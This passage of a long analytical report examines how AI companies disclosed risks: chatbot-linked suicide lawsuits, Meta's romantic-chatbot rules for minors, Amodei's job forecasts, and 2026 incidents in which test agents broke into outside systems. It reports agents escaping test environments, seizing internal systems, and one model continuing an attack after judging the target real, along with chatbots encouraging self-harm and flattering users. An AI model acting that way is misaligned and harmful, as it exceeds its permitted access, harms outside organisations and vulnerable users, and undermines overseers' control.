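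These quotations are good evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but much weaker evidence that anyone there had recognised a danger to distressed users. The team that complained of squeezed testing evaluates catastrophic risks, and Leike's team worked on preventing AI from causing catastrophic harm to humanity. According to Gizmodo, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, wrote that the Raines "expect" to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Sutskever quit over it. That expectation is not strong evidence that anyone at OpenAI had recognised the danger, though an objection that mentioned suicidal users would be.

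In its July 2022 guidelines for ChatGPT, OpenAI told the model to refuse self-harm content, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. The Raines' lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, though the words they quote are narrower. On 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced the guidelines with a rulebook called the Model Spec. In their opening summary, the lawyers quote its instructions to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. About a hundred paragraphs later they quote the whole passage, which also includes instructions to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. In February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

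The Raines believe that OpenAI made these changes to keep users talking. OpenAI may also have thought that a flat refusal would leave someone who confides suicidal thoughts worse off. The rules are consistent with either motive, and only the staff's discussions from the time could settle the question. The rules do show that OpenAI had considered self-harm by July 2022, and that by May 2024 it expected users to confide in ChatGPT about their mental health.

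OpenAI was slower to tell the public that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. On 7 August 2025 it published test results for its next model, GPT-5, alongside scores for GPT-4o. According to the Raines' lawyers, GPT-4o had scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so the drop may not be due to length alone. On 26 August, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI stated the problem plainly in a blog post, writing that it had "learned over time" that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

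In that sentence, OpenAI admits that it knew earlier but doesn't say when, so outsiders can't calculate how long disclosure took. The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI confessed only after their lawsuit exposed its single-question tests, but they took the evidence from OpenAI's own report, which had been public for 19 days. OpenAI had volunteered the numbers in a technical document that few parents would read, and it explained them to ordinary users only when it faced a lawsuit.

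OpenAI was quicker to admit another fault. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained itself in a blog post, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*. Users could see the flattery themselves, so silence would have hidden little. The episode also concerned a single update, whereas Adam's conversations had begun seven months before it.

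Only OpenAI has the conversation logs needed to count how many of its users are at risk. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning or of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Outsiders could not check these estimates. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, so even a problem that affects one in a thousand would affect more than 900,000 people.

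OpenAI says that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of their replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The improvement is large, but someone in crisis may receive many replies. If failures were independent, a user who received 100 would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one that broke the policies. Digital Trends reports that GPT-5.2 also behaved much more safely than GPT-4o in an independent study by the City University of New York and King's College London. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 21 months after its launch.

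### OpenAI's defence and the courts

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It told the court that, to the extent that anything did, his injuries resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as NBC News reported and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* repeats. If "unforeseeable" means that OpenAI could not foresee a user talking to ChatGPT about suicide, the claim is hard to reconcile with the Model Spec. The claim is easier to defend if it means that OpenAI could not foresee how a particular user would get past the safeguards.

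In the California cases, OpenAI also defends itself by calling ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Product liability law traditionally covers products rather than services. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The company also says that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support, and that it works with mental health clinicians.

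The court rulings of early 2026 were procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused a death. In February a San Francisco court ordered twelve cases to proceed together. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself, continue its suit separately from the one brought by his mother's estate.

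Causation will be hard to prove. The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Among 900 million people, many will die by suicide in any year regardless of what software they use, and people may talk to a chatbot more because they are troubled. So the count cannot show how many of these people would have lived without ChatGPT. The chat logs from each case are better evidence because a jury can read what the model wrote.

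On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida had done so. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite the age rating OpenAI chose for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If the states win, OpenAI will face a large financial cost for promises it could once make for free.

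### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's records show more clearly that staff recognized the risk, because the people who wrote them were responsible for child safety and were discussing that risk directly. In January 2024, as Meta was preparing chatbot companions, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. He wrote that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes these messages, which New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit and made public in January 2026.

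New Mexico says Mark Zuckerberg rejected his safety staff's advice. Meta's spokesman accuses the state of "cherry-picking documents" and says even these show Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. Internal messages give each side some support. In February 2024 an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romantic exchanges with underage characters. In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots open to under-18s. He seems to have accepted a narrow ban and refused wider limits. This evidence is second-hand, because the filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself.

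Journalists disclosed problems with Meta's chatbots before Meta did. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Western Journal's *Disastrous Court Docs Show Zuckerberg Knowingly Drove Forward AI That 'Sexualizes Minors'*. That August, Reuters described Meta's internal rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, Global News reports.

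Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. According to PC Gamer, Meta called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said its policies prohibit content that sexualises children. Senior safety staff had been arguing about romantic chatbots and minors since at least January 2024, so although reviewers can overlook a bad example, they would not easily have missed one on this topic. Because the rulebook was approved, it is also better evidence than any email of what the company was willing to allow.

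According to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in August 2026 to pay $567 million towards protecting young users. This was on top of a $375 million jury verdict, which found that the company had hidden the full extent of its apps' harm to mental health. The verdict concerned Meta's social networking apps in general and is not a finding about chatbots.

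### Google and Character.AI

Google's earliest known response to the risk was to hold a product back. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked there on LaMDA, a conversational model, and left in 2021 after Google reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had built. Futurism's *Bureaucracy Case Study* reports that the two men have blamed Google's caution for their departure. They then founded Character.AI. Fortune (2025) reports that a lawyer for one bereaved mother calls the unreleased chatbot the "precursor" of Character.AI.

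The refusal shows that Google saw some reason to wait, but not whether managers feared that users would become emotionally dependent, that the chatbot would state falsehoods, or that it would embarrass the company. A later event is more useful to plaintiffs who want to prove that Google knew of the danger to teenagers. Early in 2024, Google warned Character.AI that it might remove the start-up's app from its store over concerns about teenagers' safety. This account is also second-hand, since Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025) takes it from a report by The Information, a technology news site.

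In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that licensed some of Character.AI's technology and brought both founders back. Google could have distrusted the app and still wanted the engineers. Two months later Megan Garcia sued both companies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Google argues that its roles as an alleged investor, cloud provider and former employer are "far too tenuously connected" to the harm to make it liable. It has also said it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

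In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's suit, which opened the way to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents. The ruling did not confirm any of the allegations, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit asks only whether they would support a claim if they were true. That autumn Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. This was a costly step for a company popular with teenagers, but it came after a year of lawsuits.

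In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, on terms that were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The settlement spared the families a trial, but no jury would examine what Google's managers had thought of LaMDA in 2021. In October Kentucky published a less redacted version of its own complaint against Character.AI, which included conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safeguards. Days later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

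### How much the documents prove

| Company and risk | Earliest known internal evidence | First public acknowledgement | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards weaken in long conversations | Undated, but before August 2025 | 7 August 2025 in test scores, 26 August in plain words | Its own test report, then a post on the day the Raines sued |
| OpenAI: the flattering GPT-4o update | Undated discussions, then testers' doubts before the April 2025 release, by OpenAI's own account | A blog post when it withdrew the update | Its own choice, after a fault that users could see |
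| Meta: romantic chatbots and minors | January 2024 | August 2025 | Questions from Reuters, followed by documents from New Mexico's lawsuit |
| Google: teenagers' safety on Character.AI | Early 2024, according to the press | None; Google denies any role in the model | A press report and the families' lawsuits |

Meta's disclosure lag was at least 19 months. The other rows have gaps partly because plaintiffs choose the documents that help them and companies ask courts to keep others secret. Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears* reports that a judge in another case about Meta's social networks called the number of Meta's sealing requests "shocking".

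Lawsuits also repeat one another. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contain the same claim about one week of testing and the same remark about a launch party as the Raines' complaint. The remark comes from one anonymous employee, so repeating it in three complaints does not corroborate it. The eight states that sued in October share lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so they should not be counted as eight independent investigations.

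One employee's worry doesn't show that the company knew of a danger. If each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of writing down a fear about a particular harmless feature, the company will have about ten alarming messages about it. If a feature does cause harm, a lawyer can find the messages about that feature and ignore the thousands of others about harms that never happened. Sinha's message deserves more weight because child safety was his job, a more senior colleague agreed with him, and they raised the problem before the product came out.

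Companies that write little down, or avoid studying a problem, look better in court than those that investigate, because they have fewer damaging records to hand over in discovery. Meta resisted internal efforts to study how social media affected teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. A company with damaging files may therefore have been more careful than a rival with none.

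### Why users heard later than senators

Altman wrote about extinction ten months before OpenAI existed, but OpenAI did not plainly tell users that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations until almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. The comparison is a little unfair, since anyone can reason about superintelligence in advance, while engineers may have to watch a chatbot in use to find out how it fails. Even so, OpenAI already had rules about self-harm in 2022, and it built its most prominent safety tests around catastrophes.

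That choice may reflect real priorities as well as commercial interest. On the day Adam died, Altman told a TED audience that OpenAI learned to make systems safe by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Someone who expects machines that could end humanity may sincerely regard today's chatbots as practice. Meta's leaders did not have that excuse, since they dismissed talk of extinction and still did not volunteer what their child safety staff had told them.

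Companies that speak candidly about harm to users also risk having their statements used against them in court. The Raines' lawyers based one of their strongest arguments on test scores that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and the states that sued in October quote the company's admissions about agents that broke into other companies' systems.

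## Executives' warnings about lost jobs

Unlike a warning about extinction, Dario Amodei's warning about jobs can be checked in time to be useful, because it includes numbers and a deadline. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that he had told its journalists AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest.

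### What exactly Amodei forecast

Axios paraphrased the forecast, and other versions differ. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei said in a CNN interview the same month that AI could automate "up to 50%" of these jobs within five years, a prediction that would hold even if AI automated only 5% of them. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the figure of 50% within one to five years in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. But in the passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI will "disrupt" the jobs, which can happen without eliminating them.

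When Amodei repeated his "one to five years" forecast in January 2026, he moved its deadline from May 2030 to January 2031. If an executive renews a forecast every year, its deadline never arrives. The May 2025 version is the fairest one to hold him to, because it came first and includes an unemployment range. Even that version uses the word "could" and gives no probability.

Other executives were less specific. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year capable of writing code like a mid-level engineer. Axios presents Sam Altman as the optimist, quoting his 2024 essay, which said today's world would look unimaginably prosperous to a lamplighter. But its journalists also wrote that other leading AI executives had privately told them they shared Amodei's concern. If so, those executives were playing down the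 danger in public. Jacob Coxon later made the same complaint about the risk of extinction.

### Telling employers that software replaces staff

Noah Smith's imaginary microwave salesman fails because the oven would hurt his own customers. A warning about jobs doesn't have that problem, because the software is sold to employers rather than to the workers it would replace. An employer who hears that AI can do the work of half its junior staff may think mainly of the wages it would save. Axios, which had spoken to scores of chief executives, wrote that all of them were trying to work out when AI could displace large numbers of workers. Amodei gave the interview after spending a day on stage promoting his company's technology, a week after Anthropic released Claude 4.

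Amodei acknowledged to Axios that critics say, "You're just hyping it up," and said they should ask themselves what happens if the warning is right. He also suggested a "token tax", under which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies make from their models, and pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. But the suggestion costs his company nothing unless a legislature adopts the tax, and his competitors would have to pay it too.

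Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing his message when he spoke to customers at Anthropic's briefing for financial companies in New York on 5 May 2026. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which grows to fill their day and makes them about ten times as productive. A month later he was gloomier again. He said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*.

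Amodei gave the gentler version of the forecast to a room full of bankers, though he would have had good reason to give them the stronger one if it were mainly a pitch to employers. He may have changed his mind twice in a few months. If he was tailoring the message, he seems to have thought that talk of mass unemployment would put customers off, perhaps because their own staff have to agree to use the product. In that case, commercial interest would still have influenced his warning, by making it milder.

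People who dismiss the forecast also have something to gain. Jensen Huang agrees that AI will affect every job, but expects workers to lose theirs to a colleague who uses AI rather than to AI itself. His company, Nvidia, benefits if workers and employers decide they need to start using AI quickly.

### Scoring a forecast whose deadline has passed

Amodei made another forecast two months earlier, and its deadline has already passed. When asked about jobs during an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on 10 March 2025, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote practically all code (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

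Only the 90% figure in Amodei's prediction can be scored, because "I think we'll be there" is a forecast that can fail, while "may be" is compatible with any outcome. The deadline for the 90% figure was 10 September 2025. Scoring it also requires deciding whose code counts and how to measure it, and Amodei specified neither.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the forecast, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research estimated the share of Anthropic's code written by AI. The estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

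| Whose code, and which code | AI's estimated share | Did the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared software | About 50% | No |
| The same, on Anthropic's most automated teams | About 90% | Yes, but only for a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| Code by all professional programmers | No estimate, but lower | No, by a wider margin |

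Merged code is the most sensible measure, because it is what people usually mean by the code a programmer has written. On that measure, Amodei was wrong even about his own company. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the company's own figures are right, Amodei foresaw an enormous change that most people did not expect, but he expected it much too soon.

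Redwood's researcher also scored Amodei's failed prediction. "Three to six months" implies roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A sceptic who had put the chance of failure at 70% would have given twice as much probability to what happened, which forecasters call an advantage of one bit. The researcher thinks he would have outscored Amodei by slightly more than one bit, a modest lead that one lucky guess could produce. Judging anyone's forecasting reliably requires many predictions.

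Amodei's response to the failed prediction is more worrying than the failure. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei narrowed the claim to "on many teams". Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood's researcher concluded that Amodei's offhand claims deserve little trust unless Anthropic backs them with something precise and official. The researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 20%, so his criticism does not come from a belief that AI is harmless.

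The code forecast also shows why readers should not treat a forecast about tasks as one about jobs. Amodei complained that people thought he was wrong because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. In March 2025 he had said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and check that it was secure, and that they would be more productive until AI took over those tasks too. Redwood's researcher guessed that writing 90% of the code with AI would less than double an engineer's output, partly because people use AI to write a lot of low-value code.

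### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They analysed records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

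Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), which is the paper's headline figure. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young workers, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

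The authors call these facts descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. One reason to think AI contributed is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, rather than in those where they mainly use it for help. Anthropic supplied and classified that usage data, though the main result relies on a different measure of exposure to AI.

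There are also good reasons for doubt. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In the economists' main statistical comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. Further adjustments for interest rates and remote work reduce it to 8 points, with a margin of error from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. Education could be a rival explanation, but it could also be how AI has its effect, if language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

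### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler think other researchers have confused the effects of AI with those of remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train a beginner who is not in the office, so a company that lets people work from home has a reason to hire someone experienced.

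Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

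David Deming, a Harvard economist, also suspects remote work, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) also reports a New York Fed analysis that linked young graduates' unemployment to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

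Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and their 18-point gap shrank only to 15. Lambert and Schindler compared junior hires with senior ones in four countries and stopped in 2025, whereas Brynjolfsson's Stanford group counted young employees at a fixed set of American firms over a longer period. Because the same occupations rank high on exposure to both AI and remote work, neither team can separate the causes cleanly. Remote work probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring, and it would be surprising if AI explained none of it. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

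### Unemployment in late 2026

The unemployment half of the forecast is far from coming true. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). The rate is low partly because the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people over the year, as IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports. Counting all of those people as unemployed would still raise the rate only to about 4.6%. For the rate to reach 10%, about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed.

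AI may even be supporting employment for now. *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that data centre construction has helped factories and building firms add jobs in 2026 after cutting them in 2025.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. If Anthropic were using warnings of mass unemployment as a sales pitch, it would be unlikely to let him publish that finding. However, the company can now cite either the warnings or McCrory's finding, depending on which turns out to be right.

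McCrory's measure misses graduates who never got a first job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last one. He acknowledged that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had softened. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reproduces New York Fed figures that put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and underemployment at 42%. These figures indicate a poor job market for beginners, but not the loss of half the jobs.

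### What would settle it by 2030

Amodei's forecasts of entry-level job losses and of higher unemployment should be scored separately, because the first could come true without the second. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If half of those jobs vanished and everyone who held them became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than three percentage points, to below 7%. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but 10% unemployment would still almost certainly require heavy losses among experienced staff, where the Stanford economists have found no gap.

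A fair test of the forecast's entry-level half would compare employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed white-collar occupations in May 2025 and May 2030. A fall of about half would confirm the forecast if employment in less exposed jobs held up. If the 19% gap kept widening at its pace since July 2025, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Amodei would not accept that projection because he expects AI progress to speed up, but the gap would have to widen much faster than it has for his forecast to come true.

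Unemployment of 10% would not be enough to confirm the other half of the forecast, because the US rate has reached that level without AI. It hit 10% in 2009 after a financial crisis and almost 15% in the pandemic of 2020. Economists would need to find the job losses concentrated in occupations exposed to AI and in firms that had adopted it. The losses would also have to include on-site jobs, to rule out remote work as the cause. If the rate stays below 10% until the end of May 2030, this half of the forecast will have failed.

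If Amodei is right, some signs should appear earlier. Firms should start laying off staff as well as hiring fewer beginners, and experienced workers in exposed jobs should begin to fall behind. McCrory's prediction has a closer deadline. He doesn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now." If he is right in July 2027, unemployment will have to more than double in less than three years for Amodei, his boss, to be right as well.

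## How quickly companies disclosed the AI agent incidents of 2026

During tests in 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' systems without permission. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs or using websites. How the companies disclosed these incidents helps show how candid developers are about bad news concerning their own work. The disclosures can be assessed sooner than Amodei's jobs forecast, which nobody can fully check before 2030.

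A company may disclose an incident late because it took months to notice it, which suggests poor monitoring, or because it noticed quickly and then kept quiet, which suggests reluctance or too much caution. Reluctance can also slow detection, because a company that would rather not know about a problem can avoid looking for it.

The table gives the dates of five cases. The times in brackets show how long the developer took to detect the incident, and how long the victim and the public then waited to learn of it.

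| Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July (7 days) | 20 July (same day) | Breach on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July (1 day) | The victim |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August (up to 55 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days) | Late September (about 6 weeks) | Australia's prime minister |
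| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | 24 July (12 to 16 weeks for the earliest) | 27 July (3 days), though one could not be reached | 30 July (6 days) | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies, May | Late July (2 to 3 months) | Date not given | 18 September (about 7 weeks) | The Wall Street Journal |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaches an outside service, date not given | Late July | Date not given | 5 August (about a week) | The Information |

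### OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. It did not know whose model was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI's staff to strange activity by agents inside the company's network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face's records of the attack also contained traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

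A disclosure lag of one day is very short, but it is weak evidence of candour. The victim had already gone to law enforcement and held records that pointed to OpenAI, so the incident might not have stayed secret for long.

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its technical report of 26 August, however, the alarm of 19 July concerned activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI made the connection to the attack by comparing information with Hugging Face. Readers of the July statement would probably have given OpenAI's monitoring more credit than it deserved.

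The July statement did not mention several earlier warnings either. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in ways OpenAI did not allow. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

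The disclosure lag therefore depends on when OpenAI is considered to have known. The lag is one day if counted from when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. If counted from 26 May, the public learned after 56 days that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, and after 92 days that staff had seen something similar in the spring. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' behaviour in early July. This is plausible, since executives who understood it would probably not have restarted the tests. The failure looks mostly like one of detection, in which people saw the evidence but did not pass it on or recognise what it meant. However, the only account of what those leaders understood comes from OpenAI.

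### Twenty-nine days before an email to Australia

The Medicare case is worse for OpenAI, because the company had clearly identified the breach and still waited to disclose it. On 18 June an agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company discovered the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and texts the Australian government released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

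On 28 July OpenAI promised on its blog, "We'll continue to notify service owners directly." But it did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It sent the email at 2.42 am to an address for public reports of security problems, and the agency's staff first saw it the following afternoon.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. Some checking is reasonable because a false alarm wastes the victim's time, but a victim needs an early warning to fix the weakness. Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline within six days of the email, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations breached by its models.

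The same case also contains some evidence of good faith. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. A company determined to hide the breach could have said nothing. In that respect, the email, though late and badly addressed, is better evidence of honesty than the prompt announcement about Hugging Face, where OpenAI had little hope of hiding its role.

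OpenAI told the agency about the breach but not the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in late September and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was responsible for some of the delay after OpenAI told the agency. The news took nine days to reach Albanese's office from the agency's inbox, and on 18 September an agency official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Of the roughly six weeks between detection and disclosure, only the first 29 days were entirely OpenAI's responsibility.

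Kwon apologised at the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying that the response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Everyone in the room already knew the dates, so the admission revealed little about the delay. His promise to notify victims immediately in future is more useful, because outsiders can compare it with what OpenAI does next. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports a good first result: Kwon said OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

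### Four developers and one contractor

Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests how well AI models can hack, and their cases occurred because its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack, and disclosed it on 4 August.

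Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victims the company managed to reach had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the incidents might therefore have stayed secret for a while, although Irregular and its other clients were about to find out.

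Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents than to disclose them. The earliest breaches date from April, the month it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too skilled at hacking for general access. One of its models was already breaching other people's software while the company was warning about that risk, and nobody at Anthropic read the evidence in its own records for about three months.

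The post also served Anthropic's interests. It ends with a comparison to OpenAI's incidents, in which Anthropic points out that it found its own through a "proactive review" and that its models used an open connection instead of breaking out. But the post also includes embarrassing facts, including that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real. The July account was incomplete, because Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, after a researcher had resigned over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

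Meta learned of its incident from Irregular and confirmed it on 5 August, hours after The Information reported it. Because the press reported it first, nobody can tell whether Meta would have disclosed it that week anyway. Meta promised a full retrospective. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* quotes a statement that opens by blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

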